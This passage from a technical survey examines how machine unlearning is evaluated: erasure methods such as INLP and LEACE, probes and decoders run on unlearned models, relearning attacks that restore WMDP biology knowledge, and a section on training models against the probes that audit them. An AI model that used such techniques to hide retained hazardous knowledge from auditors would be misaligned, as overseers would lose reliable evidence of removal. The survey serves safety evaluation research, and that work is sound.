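| Fine part of speech | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those results give no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. Mean projection and LEACE passed the control every time. Their results show that the properties matter to BERT, but much less than the first study suggested. Erasing dependency labels with LEACE costs about 7 points, compared with 87 in the first study. Erasing fine part of speech now has a larger effect than erasing dependency labels, which reverses their original order.

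Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run. Their INLP control for fine part of speech gave 4.86 per cent, against 56.47 per cent in the original, a difference they attribute mostly to random variation in how many rounds INLP needs. They could not get the data for named entities or phrase boundaries, so the correction does not test the case that the main finding mostly depends on.

### When behaviour does not change

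In that case, the conclusion that BERT was not using phrase boundaries was inferred from unchanged behaviour, since it predicted words just as well without them. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of inference on a task where it was known what the answer depended on. The models judged whether replacing one noun phrase in a sentence produces a sentence that follows from the original. By construction, the answer depends on two features: how the new phrase relates to the old one (whether it is more general, for example), and whether the context reverses the direction of inference, as negation does.

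Rozanova and colleagues used INLP to erase both features together from a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Accuracy rose from 79.79 to 80.11 per cent. They then erased the correct answer itself, and accuracy fell by only 1.57 points. A second model lost 16.53 points in that test, but in most cases the erasure had little effect. They suspect that INLP removed too few directions from a highly redundant representation. They also treat the model's final stage as linear, but a linear stage could not score 78 per cent on activations from which no linear classifier can read the answer. Either the erasure was incomplete or the final stage was not linear.

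Phrase boundaries resemble these cases, since they have two classes and the experiment removed only 22 to 36 directions. BERT may well not use phrase boundaries at its last layer, but the experiment is weak evidence for this.

Erasure experiments can mislead when a model stores the same information more than once. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, describe a model that stores two copies of a sentence's structure. A probe may learn to use one copy while the model uses the other, so an edit guided by the probe doesn't change the model's behaviour. They estimated that the first half of BERT's activations carries 2.2 nats of information about sentence structure, the second half 2.6, and the whole only 2.7, so most of this information must be present in both halves. They then trained probes with randomly chosen inputs switched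 off, which forced the probes to use every copy. Edits guided by these probes changed the behaviour of models that had seemed not to use sentence structure. Repeated projection and LEACE would remove both copies if they were linear and in the edited layer, but neither method removes a copy stored elsewhere.

The galaxy model shows the same problem with parts of a network. Attention heads move information between tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found that a galaxy's size could be read best from one of the 12 heads in the model's first block. The model's redshift estimates depended on size, since replacing each galaxy's image with a compact blob of equal brightness cut the variance they explained from 93 to 56 per cent. Yet switching that head off barely affected the estimates, because the other 11 heads together carried the size information.

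Editing one part of a model may also change what other parts do. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model during factual recall, another layer compensated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that this is repair and attributes such effects to parts that already work against each other in the intact model. On either account, the change in output can understate what the disabled part was doing.

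### Edited activations and unedited weights

INLP and LEACE are calculations that a researcher inserts while the model runs. They leave the weights unchanged, so switching the calculation off restores the original model. Deeb and Roger judge removal by how much information about a fact remains in the weights, and by that standard these methods remove nothing. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) therefore reserves the word "persistent" for erasure that modifies weights. A developer could build a projection into the next layer by replacing its weight matrix $A$ with $AP$, where $P$ is the projection. But the weights in earlier layers that compute the property would remain, as would most of the weights in later layers that act on it.

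In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) removed most of a memorisation signal from one layer of a model, and the model could still recite the memorised texts. They trained a probe on Pythia-70M, a small open model, to distinguish texts the model had memorised, such as software licences, from close paraphrases. They measured the probe's accuracy on held-out texts and subtracted the accuracy of a control probe that distinguished between two paraphrases. Projecting out the probe's direction at the fourth layer cut this margin from 0.643 to 0.161, though it partly recovered two layers later. The model still recited the texts, with each token at most about 11 per cent less probable on average. The probe detected whether a text was memorised, not its content, so some separation between the probe's signal and the model's ability to recite is unsurprising. Still, a tester who looked only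 at the fourth layer would have seen most of the evidence disappear while the model could still produce the text.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that experiments like amnesic probing test whether a model already uses a property, while some of the best-known criticisms of them tested whether fine-tuning could teach it to. They found that, for testing current use, edits that rewrite a property, for instance from singular to plural, are more reliable than edits that delete it. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights also needs to know whether fine-tuning could restore a capability, which amnesic probing was never meant to determine.

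## What internal searches find in unlearned models

Lynch and colleagues (2024) were among the first to look inside an unlearned language model as well as test its answers. Their paper, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, included a probe for latent knowledge, and Rupa and Andy cite it as evidence that unlearning's failures recur across eight kinds of test. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measure, Don't Optimize* that researchers had compared a model's internal signal only with its behaviour at the same moment, so nobody knew whether a leftover trace meant that the knowledge could come back.

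### Readable activations behind silent outputs

Image classifiers are a convenient place to start because training one that was never exposed to the forgotten data takes little compute. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify small photographs, then applied published unlearning methods to make them forget one or more whole classes. Each network turns a photograph into a list of activations, which its final layer uses to compute a score for every class. To probe the networks, the researchers froze everything below the final layer and trained a new final layer on the full data, including the forgotten classes.

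One of the methods, SCRUB, trains a copy of the network to give different outputs from the original on the forget set and the same outputs elsewhere. After SCRUB had removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, the network never recognised that class, but the probe identified it 74.79 per cent of the time. This is no evidence that knowledge of the class survived, because the probe scored 77.35 per cent on a network trained from scratch without the class. What that network had learned by telling the other nine classes apart was enough for the probe to pick out the tenth, once the probe had labelled examples.

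The result of the comparison changes when the network has to forget more classes. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes, in per cent. The unlearned networks' own accuracy on those classes was below 6 per cent in every case.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.02 | 94.00 | 75.90 | 66.08 |
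| Never exposed | 77.35 | 67.33 | 60.94 | 30.36 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 78.23 | 66.92 | 56.90 |
| Random labels | 92.49 | 90.25 | 72.08 | 57.82 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 67.09 | 73.91 | 62.32 | 54.68 |

The Tiny-ImageNet column is good evidence of retention because the unlearned networks are much closer to the original network than to the never-exposed one. Both CIFAR-10 results for random labels, a method that retrains the network on wrong labels for the forget set, are also good evidence of retention. Several of the other gaps are only a few points.

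Gao and colleagues also explain how a network can keep its activations and still lose the class. Late in training, the activations for class $k$ bunch tightly around their average $\mu_k$, and the final-layer weights $w_k$ point in the same direction as that average. If unlearning by gradient ascent leaves the averages where they are, they prove that it ends with

$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

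The final-layer weights for the class now point in the opposite direction from the activations its photographs produce, so another class always scores higher. To check that this is enough, they let SCRUB change only the final layer. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class was again zero, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.12 per cent, slightly better than the 91.37 per cent when SCRUB changed the whole network. Every activation below the final layer was exactly what it had been before unlearning, yet the usual output tests would still count the unlearning as a success.

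Rupa and Andy made a similar comparison with a very small language model that had memorised nine secrets. They trained it to imitate a second model of the same design, which had never had a fixed secret to store. Its probability of reciting a secret fell from 0.98 to about 0.00003. A probe that separates the openings of memorised texts from other openings still scored 92 per cent on the imitator, against 66 per cent at best on the model it imitated. The comparison is fairly clean because the control model was never exposed to the secrets, though the probe again detects only that a text was memorised, not what it contains.

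### Distance from a retrained model

A single retrained network is a shaky standard, since two training runs on the same data give different activations. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten networks without one CIFAR-10 class and measured how much they differ from one another. Put the activations for a set of images into a matrix, one row per image, and call it $X$ for one network and $Y$ for another. Their main measure is

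$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}.$$

Each entry of $XX^\top$ measures how similar a network's representations of two images are, so two networks score high when they group the images in similar ways. On images of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained networks scored between 0.777 and 0.836. An eleventh retrained network, held back as a check, also scored within that range, but all seven unlearning methods scored below it.

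The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs (passes through the data) needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy on new images of that class.

| Network | CKA with retrained networks | Epochs to recover | Runs that recovered | Accuracy on other classes at recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.800 | 44–48 | 7 of 10 | 36–58 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 25–35 | 3 of 3 | 79–83 |
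| POUR-D | 0.630 | 15–16 | 2 of 3 | 77–78 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 4–5 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | not reached | 0 of 3 | – |

SSD and POUR-D regained the class sooner than any retrained network did, and with much less damage to the other classes, so they probably retained some information about it. SCRUB's quick recovery is weaker evidence of retention, because the network got every other class wrong and may have been giving the forgotten label to everything.

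Yong and colleagues link the mismatch in activations to faster recovery, but their results do not follow that pattern. Amnesiac is by far the furthest from the retrained networks and never recovered, while POUR-D is the closest of the four unlearned networks and recovered sooner than SSD. CKA cannot distinguish a network that kept the class from one that unlearning scrambled, since both can differ from a never-exposed network. The activations can even differ with no change in knowledge. Stretching them by an invertible matrix and multiplying the final layer by the inverse lowers CKA but leaves every output the same.

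### Decoders that write out the answer

A probe of a language model usually picks among a few options. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* instead uses a generative decoder, which writes a whole answer from the activations of one layer. The decoder starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output matrix. The researchers train it on 80 per cent of the forget set's questions and answers, keeping the rest of the model frozen, and test it on the other 20 per cent. They repeat this at each layer for TOFU, the news half of MUSE, and WMDP's biology questions rewritten to require free-form answers.

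On all three, the decoders recovered material that the models no longer produced. One MUSE question is what year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Models unlearned with NPO and two of its variants answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. Decoders at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005, for all three models.

RMU had appeared very effective when tested with linear probes, and the RMU model also scores lower than the NPO model on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. Yet the generative decoder extracted substantially more from the RMU model. A linear probe on four options can fail as soon as unlearning disturbs the ranking of a few tokens in one position, whereas the decoder works with a whole answer.

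But the decoder also has far more parameters with which to learn the task itself. For Llama 2 7B, the model used on MUSE, the output matrix holds about 131 million. TOFU has 20 questions on each author, so a random split by question would put most authors in both the training and test sets, and a decoder could learn an author's background from one and use it on the other. The main results compare each decoder with the unlearned model's own output. A better comparison would be the same decoder trained on a model never exposed to the forgotten material. Without that comparison, the stag-party example suggests a leak, but the size of the leak is uncertain.

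### When the internal trace disappears

Internal searches sometimes find nothing. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) wanted unlearning in a few languages to carry over to others. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on exam questions in seven languages, then used RMU to remove knowledge of high-school chemistry while keeping history and law. They trained the removal only in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and changed only one of the model's 32 layers at a time.

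The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. At layer 2, the model lost its chemistry knowledge, but also most of its German, and its accuracy on history and law in German fell from 58 to 1 per cent. At layer 30, there was no effect, and accuracy on chemistry in English stayed at 86 per cent. At layer 9, where the model represents the same question similarly in different languages, accuracy on chemistry fell to 2 per cent or less in all seven languages, while accuracy on history and law in English fell only from 84 to 77 per cent.

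Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu then used the logit lens to check whether the answers still formed in the network's intermediate layers. Before unlearning, these layers gave the right answer to chemistry questions in English an average probability of 29.39 per cent. The layer-30 edit left this unchanged, while edits at the better layers reduced it to 1.50 per cent. The corresponding figure for history and law hardly changed. From this they conclude that the method removes the knowledge rather than merely suppressing it.

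The logit lens's failure to find chemistry knowledge doesn't show that RMU removed it. RMU scrambles the input to the later layers, so the logit lens should fail there whether or not those layers still store chemistry. The later layers' weights have not changed, and putting the edited layer's old weights back would restore the model completely. The test scores also suggest that the knowledge was not simply removed. The model answered 12 per cent of the English chemistry questions correctly before the researchers taught it these questions, and 2 per cent after unlearning. If unlearning had returned the model to its earlier state, it should have scored about 12 per cent.

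The direct test would have been to fine-tune the unlearned model on a little chemistry, but the main experiments do not include this. They do establish the narrower but still useful result that an edit in three languages can suppress a subject in four others.

### Whether internal measures forecast recovery

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. Let $Y$ record whether a text belongs to the forget set, $B$ the activations of the original model on that text, and $U$ those of the unlearned model. They split what each set of activations reveals about $Y$ into a shared part and a part of its own:

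$$I(Y;B) = I_{shared} + I_{B\,only}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{shared} + I_{U\,only}.$$

They call the shared part residual knowledge. To estimate it, they train one logistic-regression probe on each model and require the two probes to make the same predictions. Whatever the probes can still predict under that constraint must be present in both models.

On TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits of residual knowledge, NPO 0.26 and RMU 0.08. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002, so the measure falls to nearly zero when the knowledge is absent. The estimates are rough, though. By the first equation, the shared part and the original model's own part must add up to $I(Y;B)$, which is the same for every unlearning method, but the published figures add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU.

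Goel and colleagues then attacked the unlearned models, in one case by fine-tuning them on a small set of harmless examples. Residual knowledge correlated with the success of this attack at 0.60 to 0.71 across three families of models, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data. This is encouraging, but the comparison pools different methods, datasets and model sizes, and part of the correlation may just reflect that gradient ascent does poorly on both measures. The probe also detects whether a question belongs to the forget set, and a model could recognise a question about an author without storing the answer.

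Song and colleagues designed a stricter test. The logit lens may fail once unlearning has shifted a model's activations, so their measure, J-Access, uses a refinement called the Jacobian lens. It first estimates how the later layers would transform the activations. If $h_\ell$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$, and $h_T$ the list at a chosen later layer, it computes

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell),$$

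where the average is over ordinary text, $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the model's usual rescaling and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The result $z$ has a score for every token.

The questions hint at a forgotten TOFU author without giving the name. Song and colleagues keep those on which the model does not produce the name, and count how often part of it still appears among the lens's top ten tokens in a band of middle and late layers. Call this rate $A$. The final score places it on a scale between two reference models:

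$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{unlearned} - A_{never\,exposed}}{A_{original} - A_{never\,exposed}}.$$

They scored 398 publicly released models, covering eight unlearning methods. The median score was 0.69, and 85 per cent of the models had a higher rate than the never-exposed model. RMU had a median of 0.88 and NPO a median of 0.00, the reverse of the order that Goel and colleagues found on the same benchmark. The two measures detect different things, and the results depend heavily on the settings used for each method. Song and colleagues found some RMU models with scores near zero. Still, a developer could support opposite claims about RMU by choosing between two reasonable internal audits.

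To test recovery, they fine-tuned some of the models on some of the forgotten authors and asked about the others. An answer counted as revived if it was poor before fine-tuning and reached half of the original model's quality afterward. They subtracted the revival rate of the never-exposed model after the same fine-tuning, which removes any gain from ordinary learning.

Models with higher J-Access revived more, with a rank correlation of +0.35. The correlation was +0.33 after controlling for each model's results on the usual tests of forgetting and general ability, and +0.45 among models made by the same method. Higher J-Access was more strongly correlated with needing fewer steps to recover (−0.70). J-Access therefore provides some information about later recovery beyond what behavioural tests provide.

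The correlation was weakest, at only +0.18, among models that had passed the behavioural test of forgetting. A developer would most want the score to work for these models, because they are the ones someone might propose to release, but a correlation this low makes it little help in choosing between them.

J-Access barely did better than chance at predicting which facts would return. The version fixed in advance scored 0.504, where 0.5 is chance, and adding it to behavioural predictors raised their score by 0.0002. Song and colleagues suspect that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, so fine-tuning on a few of them reopens it for the rest. A low J-Access reading for one dangerous fact is almost no evidence that the fact is gone.

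### Training against the probe

If a high score predicts recovery, a developer might try to train the score down. A low score would then be weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Suppose that a probe gives a low score to 90 per cent of models that have lost some knowledge and to 20 per cent of models that merely hide it. A low score is then 4.5 times as likely if the knowledge is gone. If training against the probe raises the 20 per cent to 85 per cent, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and a low score provides almost no evidence of removal.

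Song and colleagues ran this experiment by adding a penalty on J-Access to an unlearning method, with three training runs at each penalty strength. The strongest penalty lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that revived after fine-tuning rose from 28.3 to 38.7 per cent. The drop is modest, and general ability also fell, so this single case is a warning but does not establish a general rule. Ordinary unlearned models with low scores behaved differently. In one group trained by gradient ascent with a retain loss, J-Access was 0.09 and only 2.5 per cent of answers revived.

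Probe-Geometry Alignment (PGA), the method of Rupa and Andy, targets a linear probe more precisely. At each chosen layer $d$, they take the direction $\hat w_d$ that their memorisation probe uses. Training then minimises

$$\left(\hat w_d \cdot (h_{memorised} - h_{paraphrase})\right)^2,$$

averaged over layers and pairs of texts, along with an ordinary loss that protects general ability. They refit the direction every 25 steps, since it moves as the model changes. On Pythia-70M this made each token of the memorised texts about 26 times less probable, at a small cost in general ability.

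A new linear probe on the last layer then scored 0 per cent on held-out texts, where chance is 50 per cent. It misclassified every text, so reversing its answers would give a perfect score. Rupa and Andy conclude that the model's training reversed the signal without removing it, and that an auditor should always report the higher of the probe's original and reversed scores.

Part of this may have a more ordinary explanation. If training makes the differences between memorised texts and their paraphrases add up to zero, then leaving out one pair makes the remaining differences add up to the opposite of the omitted one. A probe fitted to the remaining pairs will tend to get the omitted pair backwards, even if no common signal is left. The test also used only about seven memorised texts, and with so few, shuffled labels can produce a maximum score of 93 per cent across several layers.

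Changing the type of probe revealed more. PGA trains on the activations at the last token of each text, and a fresh probe that averaged over all tokens scored 91 to 96 per cent in the middle layers. When Rupa and Andy extended the training to those averages, the fresh linear probe's score fell to about 55 per cent in those layers, but a nonlinear probe still reached 79 per cent. Each round of training worked better against the kind of probe it targeted than against others. They did not test whether fine-tuning restores the texts after PGA. When they tried relearning in a small network after other edits, the secret came back in one to three steps.

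Unlearning can also overshoot, leaving a probe less accurate on the forgotten class than it would be on a network that had never seen that class. Gao and colleagues modified several unlearning methods so that the final-layer weights always equal the class averages, which forces the training to change the activations. In one case, the probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to 31.16 per cent. The probe scored 77.35 per cent on a network never exposed to the class, yet they count the lower score as better.

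The strongest evidence for training against a probe comes from *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, whose method, PARS, repeatedly retrains generative decoders at several layers while training the model to defeat them. On MUSE news articles, PARS scored 26.8 for verbatim recitation after a short fine-tuning attack, compared with 41.3 for a version of NPO designed to resist such attacks. Its advantage on questions about the articles was smaller, at 45.3 against 50.1. On TOFU, PARS started with a lower leak score than plain NPO, 13.0 against 18.6, but both scored 20.4 after fine-tuning.

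## Recovering unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning

In a relearning test, researchers briefly fine-tune an unlearned model and measure how quickly and how fully the lost knowledge returns. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the test can reveal knowledge that probes miss, such as a fact stored in a unit that stays inactive on every probing input.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model new facts, so a model that answers correctly afterward may have either recovered the answer or learned it in the process. Some researchers train the model on the forget set itself and count the steps needed, assuming that recovering a fact takes less training than learning it. Others train on part of the forget set and test on the rest.

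### Counting the steps

Early versions of the step-counting test recorded how many steps, or how many seconds, a model needed to regain its old accuracy. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, use the whole relearning curve instead. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{RCD} = \sum_{t=0}^{n} \left(E_t - E^{*}\right),$$

where $E_t$ is the model's error on the forget set after $t$ steps of training on it, and $E^{*}$ is the error of a model fully trained on that set. The sum is small if the error falls early.

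The delay depends on both a model's starting excess error and how fast that error falls. Suppose that the excess error of two models halves at every step, and that one starts at 8 and the other at 1. Over a long run their delays are 16 and 2. The first model looks eight times as resistant, but it needs only three steps to reach the second model's starting error. An unlearning method can therefore increase the delay just by making the model's initial answers worse.

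The training procedure also matters. In tests on image classifiers, the unlearning methods ranked in much the same order at three different step sizes. But for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, Tran and Woo had to replace plain gradient descent with Adam, a training algorithm that adapts its step sizes. Adding their full method to SALUN, an existing unlearning method, halved a score for how often the generator produced nude images, from 0.500 to 0.250. The delay before relearning also fell, from 530 to 507, so the model that produced the least unwanted content relearned it fastest. They attribute the shorter delay to Adam. They did not test language models.

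Deeb and Roger object that the number of steps a model takes to relearn has no reliable baseline. If accuracy returns after 50 steps, we can interpret that only if we know how long a model never exposed to the knowledge would take. A developer can also slow relearning without removing anything, by making the model harder to train. Tran and Woo try to delay relearning as long as possible, partly by mixing random noise into the weights. But a long delay may mean that the model is damaged. In Tran and Woo's classification tests, SALUN had a long delay, but in one test its accuracy on the retained images was only 57 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for a retrained network.

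The same uncertainty affects a result from Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) in *BLADE*. Their method makes a model's predictions on the forget set close to random, and it holds up well against rephrased questions and adversarial prompts. It does worse when an attacker fine-tunes the model on the original forget data. They count this as a weakness, and it may be one, but that data contains the answers, so training on it would improve even a model that had never seen them before.

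### Testing on facts left out of the training

Deeb and Roger designed their test so that the attacker never trains on the answers being tested. The test, which they call retraining on T (RTT), has three steps.

1. Apply the unlearning method to a set of facts that the model knows.
2. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four-fifths of those facts.
3. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The training may undo a general tendency to withhold or garble the forgotten material. The model can then give the held-out facts if they are still in the weights, but training on other facts should not bring them back if they are gone.

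This works only if the facts are independent, meaning that nobody could guess one from the others and the rest of the training data. Deeb and Roger built or adapted four datasets to meet this condition.

| Dataset | Contents | Where the model learned them | Protection against overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 20th-century events and their dates | Pretraining | Each question asks for the year of a particular event |
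| MMLU | Exam questions | Pretraining | Training and test questions come from different groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining | Filters removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and random birth years | Fine-tuning | The years are random |

Pretraining is the main training run, where a model learns most of what it knows. The WMDP filter was deliberately aggressive, and most of the questions it removed were probably not duplicates.

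The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The researchers unlearned the facts as plain sentences, then retrained and tested the model on four-option questions, to guard against methods that suppress the facts in only one format. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5 per cent. They retrained on 628 questions, trying six learning rates and up to six passes through the data, and kept the best result on 157 held-out questions. They did this for two splits of each dataset.

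Their score is the recovery rate:

$$\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

Retraining the original model as well controls for any gain from practice with the question format. The recovery rate was above 88 per cent for all three methods on all three datasets of pretrained knowledge. On the Years dataset, accuracy after retraining remained high even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on material the model was meant to retain to 25 per cent. The same test on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B released by Li and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy.

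### What 88 per cent means

The recovery rate overstates recovery, because guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose that, after retraining, the original model scores 60 per cent and the unlearned model scores 53 per cent. The recovery rate is 53/60, or 88 per cent. But the original model scores 35 points above chance and the unlearned one scores 28, so only 80 per cent of the knowledge came back. A model with none of the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42 per cent.

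The correction doesn't change the conclusion about pretrained facts, since four-fifths is still most of the knowledge. But both the correction and the size of the test matter when comparing methods. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty in each accuracy at up to about 5.5 points, which is most of the gap between 60 and 53.

Another common score is how many points a model gains from retraining. This can mislead in the opposite direction. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on many unlearned versions of four models. Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU gained 28 points, starting from near chance. Models that unlearning had barely changed gained almost nothing, because they had little to recover. Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that unlearning had badly damaged gained at most 1.2 points. A small gain could therefore mean that the method removed the knowledge, left it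 alone or broke the model. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining, as well as general ability.

### Ten samples from the retain set

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, avoided re-teaching in a different way. They fine-tuned three versions of Zephyr-7B, each on only ten samples from the retain set, which shares no documents with the forget set. The first was the released RMU version. They made the other two themselves, one using NPO with a retain loss and the other using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training models to refuse, as a comparison with ordinary safety training.

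| WMDP biology accuracy (%) | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After ten retain-set samples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

The original model scored 64.4 per cent. After the correction for guessing, fine-tuning on ten samples restored RMU to 93 per cent of the original's knowledge and NPO to 70 per cent. With 1,000 samples, all three models recovered fully. RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training, even though it was meant to remove the knowledge that refusal training leaves in place.

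The ten samples could hardly have taught the model the answers, because the test has 1,273 questions and the RMU model got about 400 more of them right after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on benign, unrelated material such as Wikipedia text can also restore knowledge. Łucki and colleagues also recovered much of the lost accuracy without fine-tuning, by editing activations, removing weights or searching for prompts.

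The same paper reports one of the clearest disagreements between an internal search and a relearning test. The logit lens got at most 31.8 per cent of the biology questions right at any layer of the RMU model, compared with 66.2 per cent for the original model. It showed almost no sign of the knowledge that fine-tuning on ten samples restored.

### Whether the test teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that fine-tuning can add new information to a model, which testers then count as recovered. Their best evidence comes from Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about TOFU's invented authors. The researchers turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on others. Accuracy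 rose significantly. Something in the training questions helped it answer the others, perhaps a pattern in how the right and wrong options were written. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, a tester could have mistaken the gain for recovered knowledge.

Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about prompts. Łucki and colleagues had found a string of 100 tokens that raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9 per cent when placed before each biology question. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can hold at most about 1,500 bits, and that specifying the right option for 55 per cent of about 1,300 questions takes about 1,430. The string could therefore hold the answers in principle. But the search for the string used only six of the questions, so any information about the other answers had to come from what the models already stored.

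Their other objection is that results depend on the task. Two common ways to read a model's choice are to compare the probabilities of the letters A to D and to compare the probabilities of the answers' full text. After fine-tuning, unlearned models came close to their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, where NPO models fell especially short. Relearning also took fewer samples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. With the 100-token string, the model scored 53.9 per cent by letter but only 26.3 per cent when it had to write the answer out.

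The held-out design largely answers the objection about re-teaching, if the facts are independent. Deeb and Roger checked this for Random Birthdays by retraining a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on the held-out ones was 31.2 per cent, and part of the excess over 25 per cent probably comes from choosing the best of many training settings. They could not run the same check on the other three datasets, because Llama 3 had already learned those facts in pretraining. For those datasets, independence depends on the filtering and on the researchers' judgement, and Phi-1.5's improvement on TOFU shows that questions can look independent when they are not.

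Still, re-teaching could explain the results only if it supplied nearly all of the lost accuracy on exact dates, on exam subjects missing from the training questions, and on filtered WMDP questions. Yet the same retraining taught almost nothing about birthdays. A small leak between questions could turn a true recovery rate of 80 per cent into 88, but it could hardly produce the whole effect.

Results from this design still depend on format, since both the retraining and the test use multiple-choice questions. If a model can pick the right answers to independent questions it has not trained on, the information must be in its weights, even if the model does badly when asked to write the answers out. Success in one format is therefore enough to refute a claim that the information was removed. But it does not show that the model could explain a laboratory procedure, and failure in one format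 is weak evidence of failure in others. Feng and colleagues recommend testing several formats and setting an "injection budget", a limit on how much new information a test may add. Ten retain-set samples would fit within a much smaller budget than 628 questions.

### Facts learned in fine-tuning

Random Birthdays gave a different result from the other datasets. Its recovery rate was below 35 per cent after gradient ascent with a retain loss or training on wrong answers. Since the original model's accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, held-out accuracy after retraining must also have been below 35 per cent, close to the 31.2 per cent for a model that never saw the birthdays. By this test, the two methods had removed most of the information, but RMU had not, because its recovery rate was still high.

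An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, that retraining recovered the birthdays after unlearning. A reviewer asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. When they replaced the duplicates and reran the experiments, most of the recovery disappeared. The results for pretrained facts did not change.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes to a model, which later training can easily reverse. This is plausible, but the birthdays differ from the other facts in two ways. The model learned them in fine-tuning, and they are random, unconnected to anything else it knows. Either difference could explain the result, and one dataset is not enough to tell which does.

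In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) made closer comparisons using two models that take both images and text. They paired real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and taught the models the invented items by fine-tuning. When they applied NPO with the same settings to both, knowledge of the invented items collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight unlearning methods, partly because some barely worked and others ruined the model.

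They also give a mathematical reason to expect the difference. If a model learned some facts in fine-tuning, restoring its earlier weights removes them at no cost to what it knew before. Pretrained facts offer no such earlier state. Suppose that unlearning must lower a score for the target knowledge by $\gamma$, and that the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance moved in the weights. The weights must then move at least $\gamma/L$. Suppose also that a move of length $d$ costs at least $\mu d^2/2 - \varepsilon d$ in retained knowledge, where $\mu$ sets how steeply the damage grows and $\varepsilon$ limits any initial improvement. The cost of forgetting is then at least

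$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2L^2} - \frac{\varepsilon\gamma}{L},$$

which is positive when $\varepsilon$ is less than $\mu\gamma/2L$. The assumption about damage does most of the work, because it says that every sufficiently large change to the weights harms retained knowledge. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that it is a strong one.

Their experiment agrees with the birthday result, but it has the same confound, since all the fine-tuned items were invented. It also measures how fast knowledge disappears rather than whether it comes back. Together the two papers are good evidence that invented, fine-tuned facts are easier to unlearn, but weaker evidence about why. The reason may not matter much in practice. TOFU's facts are both invented and fine-tuned, so success on TOFU is poor evidence that a method would remove what a model learned about viruses in pretraining.

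### Methods built to withstand retraining

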